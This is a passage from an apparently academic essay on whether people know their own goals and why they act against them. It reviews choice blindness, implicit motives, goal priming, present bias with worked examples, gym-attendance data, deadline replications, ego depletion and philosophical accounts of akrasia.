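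Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They accepted that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do. Goals are much more like plans than like the position of a stocking, so the results are consistent with people knowing what they are trying to do while misjudging which details of a situation influenced them.

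Bem and McConnell had students write essays against their own opinions, which shifts people's opinions if they feel they chose freely to write. Bem and McConnell then asked what the students had thought a week earlier. Students whose opinions had changed reported their new opinion as the old one. If the same happens with goals, a person could revise a goal and sincerely deny that anything had changed.

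People nevertheless feel that they know directly why they act. Psychologists call this the introspection illusion, a term associated with Emily Pronin, who found that people trust their own introspection more than other people's. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that the feeling arises because people know a great deal about themselves that others don't, such as what they are attending to and what they felt last time, and mistake this for direct knowledge of the process that produces their actions. People also rarely get feedback that would correct them. For example, an insomniac who blames stress can always find some stress in their life that seems to confirm the explanation.

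### Choice blindness

The stocking study shows that position influenced shoppers as a group, but any one shopper who denied this might have been right. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to test individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked the participant to explain the choice.

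Participants caught 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) as they happened, and at most 26% when every form of detection was counted, including remarks in later interviews. They were as confident, detailed and emotional when explaining choices they had not made as when explaining choices they had. Some explanations had to be false because they cited a feature that only the rejected face had. Others fitted the original choice. For example, one participant holding a picture of a solemn woman said he had chosen her for her smile. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness. Hall (2010) found the same effect with tastes and smells, where participants detected no more than a third of the swaps.

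Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, tried the method on political attitudes during the 2010 Swedish election campaign. Participants marked how they intended to vote and rated 12 statements on which the left and right coalitions disagreed, such as whether to raise petrol taxes. For 113 of them, the experimenter secretly filled in a second form favouring the other side and stuck it over the original. The experimenter then asked them to justify some of the altered answers, added up their score with them, and asked again how they would vote. A control group of 47 went through the same steps with their real answers.

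Participants corrected 22% of the altered answers they had to justify, usually saying that they had misread the question. Although 53% of participants corrected at least one answer, 92% ended up with a score that contradicted their original position and accepted it as their own. Participants who called themselves politically engaged were no better at noticing the changes.

### Whether a false choice changes later preferences

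The Swedish participants' voting intentions moved by an average of 15.9 mm towards the false score on a 100 mm line, compared with 1.7 mm in the control group. Ten per cent switched from one coalition to the other, and another 19% went from a definite preference to being undecided. Hall and his co-authors' main figure, 48% open to changing sides, is less impressive because it includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. The second measurement also came minutes after the false feedback, so it is weak evidence of how anyone voted. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) used a similar procedure in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions.

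Memory seems to shift more reliably. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants who hadn't noticed that their answer had been swapped later misremembered their original answer in the direction of the swap 68% of the time. They gave a different answer for only 19% of the unaltered statements.

Researchers have also tested whether real choices change preferences. In the classic experiment, people rate some items, choose between two they like about equally, and rate them again. The chosen item's rating usually rises. Johansson (2013) describes the economist Keith Chen's objection that this could be a statistical artefact. The first ratings are rough, so the choice may reveal an existing preference that those ratings missed, which then shows up in the second ratings. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled experiments designed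 to avoid the artefact and concluded that choosing does change preferences. This makes it more plausible that falsely believing one made a choice could also change them, though the direct evidence for this is mixed.

### Noticing without saying so

All of this assumes that participants who accepted a swap had failed to notice it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) challenged that assumption with a computer version of the task. The researchers measured pupil size because pupils widen when people are surprised. In the first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and each person's choices were swapped eight times. Participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the trick, participants identified 83% of the swaps they had let pass, and their pupils had widened on those trials too. Some had thought they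 pressed the wrong key, and many of those who never spoke up had taken the swaps to be part of the experiment.

If people knew they were defending a picture they had not chosen, they improvised their explanations to keep the experiment going, and those explanations show nothing about self-knowledge. Social pressure clearly plays some part. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) found that participants reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable.

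But the challenge is weaker for the original experiment than for computer versions. When Grassi and colleagues repeated their test with faces, their 23 participants could later identify only 20 of 68 unreported swaps, or 29%. Strangers' faces are hard to remember, so many of these participants may simply have forgotten whom they had chosen. Johansson also told the British Psychological Society that interviews after his experiment had ruled out fear of speaking up. On balance, choice blindness seems to be real but smaller than the early detection rates suggest, and most likely when people care little about the choice or remember it poorly, which is rarely true of their final goals.

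### Implicit and self-reported motives

Psychologists measure motives in two ways. One is a questionnaire, which might ask people whether they enjoy difficult tasks or like to be in charge. Their answers give their self-reported, or explicit, motives. The other is the picture-story exercise, in which a participant writes a short story about an ambiguous picture, perhaps of two people in a laboratory. Trained coders then count certain themes in the story. A character who wants to do something exceptionally well counts towards achievement, one who values a friendship towards affiliation, and one who wants to impress or influence others towards power. Psychologists call these motives implicit because they think people write about what motivates them whether or not they are aware of it.

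Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, combined 56 samples with a total of 6,151 people. The correlation between implicit and explicit measures was 0.13 overall, with 0.14 for achievement, 0.12 for affiliation and 0.04 for power. The correlation for power was indistinguishable from zero, so knowing how strongly someone says they want power is almost no help in predicting how often power will appear in their stories.

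One explanation is that the stories are a poor instrument. Random error in either measure lowers the correlation between them:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the correlation between the motives themselves, and $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for no random error. Suppose the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and the stories 0.5. Even if 0.13 is a raw figure, the true correlation would then be about $0.13/\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.5} = 0.21$. For the true correlation to be 0.8, the stories would need a reliability of about 0.03, which is almost pure noise.

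William Spangler's 1992 meta-analysis of achievement motivation found that story measures predicted outcomes somewhat better than questionnaires did. Story measures did especially well where the work itself offered a challenge, while questionnaires did best where other people set the standard. Pure noise would not predict outcomes, so unreliability probably explains only a little of the gap between the two kinds of measure.

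The stories and the self-reports may measure different things, as the psychologist David McClelland and his colleagues argued, so the stories don't necessarily reveal people's true goals. On their account, implicit motives are dispositions to find certain experiences rewarding, while self-reported motives belong to a separate system that includes a person's deliberate goals. *Relationships between implicit motives, self-attributed motives, and personal goal commitments* supports this with data from 309 people in the United States and Germany, whose goal commitments matched their self-reported motives and were mostly unrelated to their implicit ones.

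Schultheiss (2021) argues in *Discrepancies Between Explicit Feelings of Power and Implicit Power Motives* that a popular test in which people look at pictures and tick statements, rather than write stories, measures something close to self-reported motives. A finding of "hidden" motives can therefore also depend on the format of the test the researcher chose.

This is still the best evidence that people's motives can be opaque to them. If Nora's stories are full of applause but her questionnaire answers emphasize her love of music, she probably misunderstands what rewards her. Whether admiration is also one of her goals depends on whether she acts to get it, which the stories alone cannot show.

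### Goals that start outside awareness

A bolder claim is that people's surroundings can trigger a goal without their knowing. In 2001 the psychologist John Bargh and colleagues had participants complete a word puzzle that contained either neutral words or words such as "strive" and "attain". Those who had seen the achievement words did better on the tasks that followed. Bargh's group also reported that the effect grew stronger after a five-minute delay, and that people persisted when they met obstacles. Both are signs of pursuing a goal, whereas the effect of merely activating an idea should fade. The researchers concluded that the words had triggered a goal to perform well, which people pursued without knowing it.

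Weingarten, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *From Primed Concepts to Action*, pooled 352 effects from 133 studies of this kind and found a small average effect ($d$ between 0.33 and 0.35). Here $d$ is the difference between the group averages, measured in standard deviations, so the average primed participant would score higher than about 63% of the unprimed ones. *On Priming Action* (2016), a summary of the same work, reports that the effect was larger for goals that people valued and smaller when they had a chance to satisfy the goal first. This pattern fits the activation of a goal better than a passing association. Another meta-analysis, *Priming Behavior* (Dai, 2023), found a moderate effect.

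In 2013 Christine Harris and colleagues tried to replicate two of the original experiments by Bargh's group, with 98 and 66 participants, and found no effect in either, with or without the five-minute delay. Their samples were too small to rule out an effect of a third of a standard deviation, but most of the original studies were also small. Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) makes this a central objection to the whole literature.

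If the true $d$ is 0.33, an experiment with 25 people per group will reach statistical significance only about one time in five, when it happens to find an effect of at least 0.57. To reach significance four times in five, it would need about 145 people per group. If journals mostly publish significant results, the literature will contain many large effects whatever the true effect size. Weingarten and colleagues looked for this bias and found little, but such tests are unreliable when the studies differ as much as these do. Goal priming is weak evidence for anything unless large preregistered experiments find the effect.

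Even if the original claims were true, they would show less about goal opacity than the phrase "unconscious goal" suggests. Students taking a test usually want to do well and would say so. A word puzzle that made them try harder would have raised the priority of a goal they already knew they had. They would not know that the puzzle had this effect, much as the shoppers did not know about the effect of position.

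### Misjudging what will satisfy

In 1998 Daniel Gilbert and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after getting or being refused tenure, a permanent post. The professors expected a large difference between the two outcomes. Among former assistant professors who had been through the decision, those who got tenure and those who were refused it differed much less in happiness. The predictions and the reports of actual happiness came from different people, so some other difference between them could have contributed to the result.

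In a 2003 study, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues followed students whose university assigned them to halls of residence at random. Before the assignment, the students predicted how happy they would be in each hall, and they expected to be much happier in desirable halls than in undesirable ones. A year later, where they lived made little difference to their happiness. In their predictions, they had concentrated on features that varied between halls, such as the buildings, and given too little weight to their social life, which was good in most halls.

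Linda Levine and colleagues objected in 2012 that part of this error comes from how researchers word their questions. When researchers ask a voter how she will feel if her candidate loses, she tends to predict her feelings about the loss. If they later ask only how she feels in general, her answer also reflects things like her work and the weather, so her prediction looks exaggerated. Levine's group found that people were considerably more accurate when both questions referred to the event. Gilbert and Timothy Wilson replied that the error persists in studies without this flaw. The error probably does persist in those studies, but it is smaller than the early work suggested.

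Someone who makes a bad forecast of this kind may still know her own goals. If a lecturer wants tenure so that she can work on an unfashionable problem, it hardly matters that she overestimates how happy tenure will make her. If she wants tenure only as a means to happiness, she knows her final goal but has misjudged how well tenure serves it. The standard model allows for that mistake, since an agent can have false beliefs about the results of its actions.

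The neuroscientist Kent Berridge found that what animals pursue can differ from what they enjoy. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do, so an experimenter can gauge their pleasure without measuring how much they eat. In 1989 Berridge and colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' brains. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding, yet they still licked their lips as before when the experimenters put sugar solution in their mouths. In a later experiment, electrical stimulation of another brain area made rats eat far more without showing more signs of pleasure. Berridge concluded that dopamine drives wanting, the motivation triggered by a reward or a reminder of it, and that liking depends on other brain systems.

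Some evidence suggests that wanting and liking are also separate in people. Marco Leyton and colleagues found that lowering dopamine in cocaine users reduced their craving but not the high. Berridge and Terry Robinson explain addiction as wanting that grows with repeated use while liking stays level or falls.

An observer who infers what people enjoy from what they pursue will therefore sometimes be wrong, which makes it harder for machines to learn human goals from behaviour. The people themselves may not be mistaken. Many addicts know that they crave the drug, that they no longer enjoy it much and that they would rather be without it. They can identify their goal but act against it. Goal opacity arises when someone takes her craving as proof of enjoyment and keeps saying, for example, that she smokes because she likes it.

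### The case that people know themselves fairly well

Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014) that most evidence for unconscious influences rests on weak tests of awareness. They said a good test must ask only about information that bears on the behaviour, take place during the behaviour or straight after it, make it as easy as possible for people to retrieve what they know, and be unaffected by things that don't affect the behaviour, such as embarrassment.

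They argue that shoppers in the stocking study were asked about the wrong thing. Suppose shoppers look at the stockings from left to right and switch to the next pair whenever it seems at least as good as the best so far. With identical pairs, that rule favours the last. The immediate cause of the choice is then a judgement of quality, which is what the shoppers reported. Position influenced them only by setting the order in which they looked, so they could truthfully say that they did not choose a pair because it was on the right.

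In the Iowa gambling task, people draw cards from four decks, two of which lose money in the long run. In 1997, Antoine Bechara and colleagues reported that players began to avoid the bad decks before they knew which decks were bad. Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the task in 2004 with more detailed questions and found that players who chose well could usually say which decks were better. The earlier questions had been too vague to detect what the players knew.

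Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, measured how much people know about their own everyday choices. When someone chooses between options with several features, a simple model gives each option a total value:

$$V(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is how good option $x$ is on feature $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight the person gives that feature. For someone choosing a flat, the features might be rent, size and distance from work. Researchers can estimate the weights from a series of choices and compare them with the weights people say they used. Across the studies by Morris and colleagues, the average correlation between the two ranged from 0.57 to 0.86. Between a third and a half of participants, two to three times as many as chance would produce, also correctly identified every aspect of their method, such as whether they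 had ignored some features. A group of decision scientists had predicted that people would know much less about their own weights.

*Parental rights or parental wrongs* found only a limited match between how important parents choosing between schools said each feature was and the weight it had in their choices, with an average correlation of 0.39. The parents also stated weights for the features, and using these instead of the weights inferred from their choices would have changed 16% of 2,828 decisions.

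However, the two correlations are not directly comparable, because they measure different kinds of self-knowledge. Morris and colleagues tested whether each person could say which features mattered more to them than others. The figure for parents shows whether parents who rated a feature as more important also gave it more weight than other parents did. A mother could know that teaching matters more to her than uniforms without knowing whether she cares about teaching more than other parents do. Even with a correlation of only 0.39, the stated weights led to the same choice in 84% of cases.

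In these choices, people also compare a few labelled features. Nobody tells Nora to weigh "audience present" against "quality of music" when a quartet calls, and she has reasons not to want to know the answer. The evidence for accurate self-knowledge is strong where the relevant considerations are obvious and the person's self-image is not at stake, but it is much less informative about motives that people would rather not have.

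### Hidden, unsettled or constructed

When someone's account of her goal doesn't match her behaviour, a natural explanation is that her real goal is hidden. In Nora's case, that would mean she has wanted admiration all along. Her choices should then follow a pattern that her own account misses, and the pattern should hold when circumstances change. She should accept an obscure group's offer of recordings that will make her famous, even without a live audience, and she should lose interest in a concert if it is anonymous.

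She may instead have no settled goal. She likes music, applause, company and being good at something, but may not rank them consistently. Her refusals may look like a search for admiration only because an observer has picked out the ones that fit. If so, her choices should vary with mood and recent events, and no single hidden goal should predict them much better than her own account does.

A person may also construct a goal when someone asks about it. *Depolarizing American voters*, in which US voters received false feedback about their own survey answers, offers a similar explanation, that people infer what they must think from what they have apparently said. A person who asks herself why she left medicine might look at her cello, conclude that she must love music for its own sake, and from then on turn down work that does not fit. Her stated goal would then be a good guide to her later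 choices, even though it poorly explains her earlier ones.

In a 2003 study, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy items such as wine and a keyboard at a price set by the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with higher numbers offered much more, but they were consistent about which items were worth more. They seem to have already had a ranking of the items and made up the amounts when asked.

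These readings differ on what, if anything, the person is wrong about. If Nora has a hidden wish for admiration, her claim to value music for its own sake is false. If her goals are unsettled, her mistake is to think that she has one clear aim, and a psychologist who tells her she "really" wants admiration makes the same mistake. If she forms the goal as she answers, her answer may become true because she gives it. Laboratory experiments rarely separate these possibilities, because researchers tend to question people once, about a single choice. A better test would be to ask people about their goals, vary the rewards over several months, and see whether their choices follow their stated goal, a different stable goal, or neither.

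## How people act against goals they hold

People can know what their goals are, keep them, and still fail to act on them. Nora's evenings in front of the television looked like this, but an observer sees only that she meant to practise and didn't. She may have been in conflict, watching television while still judging that practice was better. She may have changed her mind about practising that evening. Or the lapse may be noise, meaning chance variation in her behaviour or measurement error. Only conflict is a clear case of acting against a goal one still holds, and most of the research was not designed to distinguish it from the other two.

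### The gap between intention and behaviour

Psychologists call the shortfall between what people intend and what they do the intention-behaviour gap. The best evidence about its size comes from experiments that strengthen some people's intentions and then compare their behaviour with that of a control group. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 47 such experiments. The treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations on average, but changed behaviour by only 0.36. The average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group, but did more of the intended behaviour than only about 64% of the group.

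Surveys that measure intentions first and behaviour later find similar results. McDermott (2016) cites an average correlation of 0.53 from a 2002 review, so intentions accounted for 28% of the variation in behaviour. Later estimates are lower. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* estimates 18% to 23%. For exercise alone, *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) found a correlation of 0.41 across 92 studies and 47,548 people, or about 17% of the variation.

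However, the correlation between intention and behavior can be high even when people fail to do what they intended. If everyone went to the gym exactly twice a week less than they intended, the correlation would be perfect. *Beyond the cross‐section* therefore treats research on explained variation separately from research on action control, which looks at whether people carry out their intentions. Failure to do so is common. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1) Vaccine* cites Paschal Sheeran's figure that about 47% of people who intend to act do not. In *From Intention to Enactment*, a study of Chinese undergraduates, more than a third of those who intended to exercise regularly later reported that they had not.

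Some people fail to do what they said they intended because they fall ill, forget or decide that they have better things to do, and some never had the intention they reported on the questionnaire. Gollwitzer's students mostly finished their Christmas project if they had decided when and where to start, which suggests that many failures come from the lack of a plan. In the later exercise studies, planning also helped to distinguish the students who exercised from those who only intended to. A person who only needed a plan was probably not struggling against a conflicting desire. Sheeran's 47% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of those intentions that failed because of such a conflict.

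### Present bias

Economists have a more specific explanation, on which people fail at a predictable moment. They suppose that people give extra weight to whatever happens now, which is called present bias. A common formula for it, which the economist David Laibson made popular in the 1990s, is:

$$V_t = u_t + \beta \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \delta^k\, u_{t+k}$$

Here $V_t$ is the value a person puts on a plan on day $t$, and $u_t$ is the benefit minus the cost on that day. The factor $\delta$ represents ordinary discounting, which shrinks a benefit a little more for each day of delay. The factor $\beta$, between 0 and 1, shrinks all later benefits and costs by the same proportion. When $\beta = 1$, there is no present bias.

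Suppose exercise takes 6 units of effort today and yields 9 units of wellbeing tomorrow. One person halves all delayed amounts but otherwise does not discount them ($\beta = 0.5$, $\delta = 1$). The table compares her with two people who have no present bias.

| | Value the day before | Value on the day | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No present bias, $\delta = 0.9$ | 0.9 × (−6) + 0.81 × 9 = 1.89 | 0.9 × 9 − 6 = 2.1 | Plans to go and goes |
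| No present bias, $\delta = 0.5$ | 0.5 × (−6) + 0.25 × 9 = −0.75 | 0.5 × 9 − 6 = −1.5 | Never plans to go |
| Present bias, $\beta = 0.5$, $\delta = 1$ | 0.5 × (9 − 6) = 1.5 | 0.5 × 9 − 6 = −1.5 | Plans to go and stays at home |

Impatience alone does not produce the reversal. The person in the second row is very impatient, but going has a negative value for her on both days, so she never plans to go. Without present bias, bringing a plan one day closer divides its whole value by $\delta$, which cannot turn a positive number into a negative one. With present bias, the cost doubles in weight on the day itself because it is no longer delayed, while the benefit is still a day away.

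It makes more sense to describe present bias as a conflict between what a person wants for a given day in advance and what she wants when the day comes. In one sense she has changed her mind, because on the day she prefers staying at home to exercising. But she has learned nothing new, and that evening she will again prefer to exercise the next day rather than rest.

If she can foresee the conflict, she can use a commitment device, which is an arrangement that penalizes or prevents departing from a plan later. Suppose she agrees the day before to pay a fine of 2 on the spot if she stays at home. On the day, staying at home is worth −2 and going is still worth −1.5, so she goes. She is willing to agree because she expects to exercise and never pay. Someone without present bias has no use for the fine, and would risk having to pay it if she fell ill.

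Economists call a person sophisticated if she foresees her own present bias and naive if she doesn't. The naive person sees no need for a fine because she believes she will go anyway. She can also put off a small chore indefinitely. Suppose cancelling a membership takes effort worth 1, and each day of delay wastes 0.3 in fees she pays later. Cancelling today counts as 1 to her, but cancelling tomorrow counts as only 0.5 × (1 + 0.3) = 0.65, because she gives later burdens half weight. She puts it off until tomorrow, when she faces the same choice.

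### Paying for a gym and not going

Gym attendance is useful for studying how people act against their goals, because exercise takes time and effort now and brings benefits later, and gyms record who attends. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) analysed three years of contracts and daily attendance for 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. Members on a monthly contract costing over $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid more than $17 a visit when they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. Eighty per cent would have saved money by paying per visit, and the average loss was about $600 out of total payments of about $1,400 per member.

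Gym users predicted 9.5 visits a month but made 4.17. Monthly members let an average of 2.31 full months pass between their last visit and the end of their contract, which at $70 a month meant paying more than $160 for a gym they had stopped using. A member who foresees her own lack of self-control might accept a bad price for a flat-fee contract as a commitment device, since each further visit is then free, but this would not explain either finding. Members who chose the monthly contract were also 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than those who had committed to a year, although they had paid extra for the right to leave.

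Naive present bias accounts for all of this. Members overestimate how often they will go and keep planning to cancel soon. DellaVigna and Malmendier acknowledge that another kind of overconfidence fits just as well. People may overestimate how efficient they will be in future, for example by imagining that next month will be less busy. Pressure from sales staff could also explain many of the findings, but not the mistaken predictions.

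The gym records are therefore strong evidence that people mispredict their own behaviour, and weaker evidence that they act against their goals. A member who stays late at work because her job matters more to her has made a bad forecast but hasn't acted against any goal. The gap between predicted and actual visits is probably too large to be pure noise, since random errors would lead about as many people to underestimate as to overestimate.

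### Deadlines people set for themselves

Commitment devices should give better evidence of conflict, because people who adopt them seem to expect that conflict. Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002), in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, reported two field studies and a laboratory study in which people set themselves deadlines with penalties for missing them. Anyone without a self-control problem could have worked to the same timetable without risking a penalty.

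In the laboratory study, 60 people proofread three tedious texts over three weeks. They earned 10 cents for each error they found and lost $1 for each day they were late. One group had evenly spaced deadlines, another chose its own, and a third had only the final deadline. People with evenly spaced deadlines did the best work and reported spending about 84 minutes on the texts, compared with 70 for those who chose their own deadlines and 51 for those with only the final one. Ariely and Wertenbroch concluded that people recognize their tendency to procrastinate but only partly solve the problem on their own.

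That conclusion is now in doubt. *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (2024) repeated the laboratory study with 120 people, 40 in each group, and doubled the pay and penalties. The deadlines made no detectable difference to the number of errors found, the days late or the money earned. The version published in *Psychological Science* in July 2026 reports the same result. The table includes $F$, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. Chance alone would produce a value of about 1, and a value above roughly 3 would be statistically significant here.

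| | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 | 120 |
| Participants who submitted all three texts | 60 | 54 |
| $F$ for errors found | 19.1 | 0.2 |
| $F$ for days late | 14.0 | 1.1 |
| $F$ for payment | 25.6 | 0.8 |
| Correlations between a person's scores on different texts | −0.21 to 0.48 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| Reported times ending in 0 or 5 | 38 of 180 | 145 of 162 |

The last two rows concern the quality of the original data. Someone who finds many errors in one text would normally find many in the next, whether through skill or effort, but there is hardly any such pattern in the original data. People also tend to round when they estimate how long something took them, but the original participants apparently did not.

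The replication also has limits, since participants worked on a computer instead of on paper, and groups of 40 could be too small to reveal a modest benefit. But two earlier studies, one by Alberto Bisin and Kyle Hyndman and one by Nicholas Burger and colleagues, found that deadlines or intermediate targets could make performance worse. The claim that evenly spaced deadlines cure procrastination no longer has good support.

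The demand for deadlines replicated better. Of the 40 people in the replication who could choose, 37 set deadlines for the first two texts. This is consistent with people foreseeing a conflict, though an experimenter who offers a deadline may also make accepting one seem the responsible thing to do. People who attended a session on a Friday set their first deadline an average of 12.6 days before the end, compared with 4.7 days for those who came on a Tuesday. The researchers could find no reason for this difference, so noise or some unnoticed influence must have affected how strictly people bound themselves.

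In the replication's most striking failure, which was unrelated to deadlines, 51 people came to the laboratory, signed up for paid work and never submitted even the first text. Nineteen of them didn't log in again, and the other 32 opened the text. Each could have earned another $5 by submitting three blank forms, which would have taken about 30 clicks. Some may have meant to come back and kept putting it off, which would be conflict. Others may have looked at the first page and decided that the work wasn't worth the money, which would be a change of mind.

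### Willpower as a limited resource

In 1998 the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed instead that people give in because all acts of self-control draw on one limited resource, so using it for one task leaves less for the next. They called the resulting state ego depletion. In their best-known experiment, people who had resisted a plate of chocolates gave up sooner on a frustrating puzzle. The theory implied that a person could sincerely hold a goal and fail at it because she had spent the day resisting other things.

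A 2010 meta-analysis of 198 tests of ego depletion, the idea that using self-control temporarily weakens it, found an average effect of about 0.6 standard deviations. In 2015 Evan Carter and Michael McCullough argued that journals had mostly published studies that found the effect. After correcting for this, they estimated an effect of 0.2 that they could not distinguish from zero. Other researchers objected that such corrections are imprecise, so the field turned to large new experiments with plans fixed in advance.

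In 2016 about two dozen laboratories tested 2,141 people with a single procedure and found no depletion. Baumeister objected that the task differed from those his group had used. Kathleen Vohs, one of his longtime collaborators, then led a project with 36 laboratories and 3,531 people, which found an effect of only 0.06 standard deviations. Even if it were real, an effect that small would explain little about why people break resolutions. Much of the original pattern was probably noise that selective publication had made look like a finding.

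People do get tired and give in. The failed replications count only against the idea that a few minutes of self-control measurably drain a common reserve. Michael Inzlicht and Brandon Schmeichel proposed instead that effort shifts people's motivation and attention away from what they ought to do and towards what they would enjoy. A 2020 experiment with 686 people gave this some support. After a demanding task, participants seemed less interested in further effort but no less able to restrain a response. On this account, someone who gives up after a hard day has temporarily changed her priorities. Whether she is also in conflict depends on what she thinks she ought to be doing, and how long she persists at puzzles doesn't measure that.

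### Whether akrasia is possible

The discussion so far has assumed that people can act against their own judgement, which some philosophers deny. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates claims that nobody who knows or believes that a better course is open to him will continue with a worse one. On his view, if Nora watches television, she thinks at that moment that watching is better, and what looks like conflict is a mistake or a change of mind.

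The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out a modern version of this view by the moral philosopher R. M. Hare. Hare held that judgements such as "I ought to practise" serve to guide action, so anyone who makes one must also accept the command "let me practise". Anyone who sincerely accepts a command obeys it if they can. On this view, Nora either cannot practise, because some desire overpowers her, or does not sincerely think that she ought to, and perhaps means only that other people would say she ought to.

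Both things happen, but they do not seem to cover every case. J. L. Austin described a diner who takes two portions of ice cream when there is one for each guest. He may be going against his principles, yet he acts calmly and in control. An incentive can also test whether someone is unable to act. If Nora would leave the sofa at once for $100, she was able to leave it all along.

In a 1970 paper, the philosopher Donald Davidson tried to show how such cases are possible. On his definition, a person acts akratically if she does one thing intentionally, believes that she could do another, and judges that the other would be better, all things considered. His difficulty was that he also accepted two principles that seem to rule this out:

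- If a person wants to do $a$ more than $b$ and believes she is free to do either, she will intentionally do $a$ if she intentionally does either of them.
- If a person judges that $a$ would be better than $b$, she wants to do $a$ more than $b$.

Together they imply that nobody intentionally does what she judges to be worse. Davidson's solution was to distinguish judging something better "all things considered" from judging it better outright. A detective may see that all the evidence so far points to the colonel without concluding that the colonel did it. Likewise, Nora may see that all the reasons she has considered favour practice without concluding that practice is better. The two principles apply only to the outright conclusion, which she never draws. She does not contradict herself, but she is irrational, because a rational person would act on what all her reasons support.

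Michael Bratman objected with the example of Sam, who is drinking heavily even though he has to get up early. Sam tells a friend that it would be best to stop, but keeps drinking. He seems to have drawn the outright conclusion and to be ignoring it, which Davidson's principles do not allow. Philosophers such as Alfred Mele therefore reject the second principle. They think that how strongly a person wants something can be out of proportion to how highly they value it, for instance when a reward is close at hand.

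Mele's view fits well with present bias, but it separates what a person wants most from what she judges best. The economists' formula doesn't, because it gives her only one value for each option at each moment. When the value of exercise falls to −1.5 on the day, she may have changed her mind about whether she ought to go. If she still thinks she ought to, the −1.5 measures only what she wants, and staying at home is akratic. Attendance records would be the same in both cases, so someone would have to ask her at the time to tell which it was. Her answer would be open to the doubts about self-knowledge that apply to any report of motives.

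Richard Holton argued in a 1999 paper, which *Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007) discusses, that the central cases of weakness of will are those in which people fail to act on their intentions. He thinks philosophers have wrongly concentrated on a different failure. On his account, people are weak-willed when they revise an intention they should have kept, but not when they revise one for a good reason. He was especially interested in resolutions, which people make because they expect to be tempted.

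On Holton's view, weakness of will and akrasia can occur separately. Suppose Nora resolves to practise at seven, sees a trailer at five to seven, and persuades herself that a rest would do her more good. She is weak-willed because she has given up her resolution too easily, but she is not akratic, because she is acting on her current judgement. If instead she thinks all evening that she ought to practise, but never resolves to and doesn't do it, she is akratic without breaking any resolution. Weakness of will in this sense resembles abandoning a goal, but it is smaller and temporary, since the person usually still wants the larger thing that the resolution served.

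Holton also claimed that his account matched what people ordinarily mean by weakness of will. He later tested this claim with Joshua May in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, and they concluded that neither Mele's account nor Holton's earlier one was quite right, and that several factors affect whether people apply the term. This settles little about the failures themselves, because people can both act against their judgement and abandon resolutions too soon, whichever of the two they call weakness of will.

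Most of these philosophers treat akrasia as a defect, but Nomy Arpaly and others argue that it can be more rational than following one's judgement. Arpaly imagines Emily, who has always believed she should complete a doctorate in chemistry. Emily is restless and sad, and her talents lie elsewhere, but she discounts this whenever she reconsiders. One day she quits on impulse, still believing that she ought to stay. She acts on feelings that reflect good reasons she had left out of her judgement. Defenders of the traditional view can reply that Emily was lucky, since she did what she herself considered unreasonable. The example still shows how acting against a goal can be an early sign that the goal needs revising. Nora's case would have been similar if she had walked out of medical school while still convinced that she should become a doctor.

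### Circular preferences

An akratic person has a definite judgement and acts against it. Other choices seem inconsistent because no ranking fits them. Someone who prefers $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$ has circular, or intransitive, preferences. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the number for $A$ would have to be higher than itself. Such a person might pay for each swap in an endless round of trades, which is the basis of the money-pump argument.

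In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky looked for preferences of this kind with five gambles. The first offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble offered a slightly better chance of a slightly smaller prize than the one before, down to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. He showed the odds as shaded parts of a circle, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay. He expected people to choose between neighbours by the size of the prize, but to choose between the first and the last by the odds, where the difference was obvious. If they did, they would prefer each gamble to the next, but the last to the first.

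Each participant chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other choices in between. People do not always choose the same way, so Tversky counted one gamble as preferred to another if the participant chose it at least half the time. His test, now called weak stochastic transitivity, was that a participant who prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$ should also prefer $A$ to $C$. Several participants failed it in the way he had predicted.

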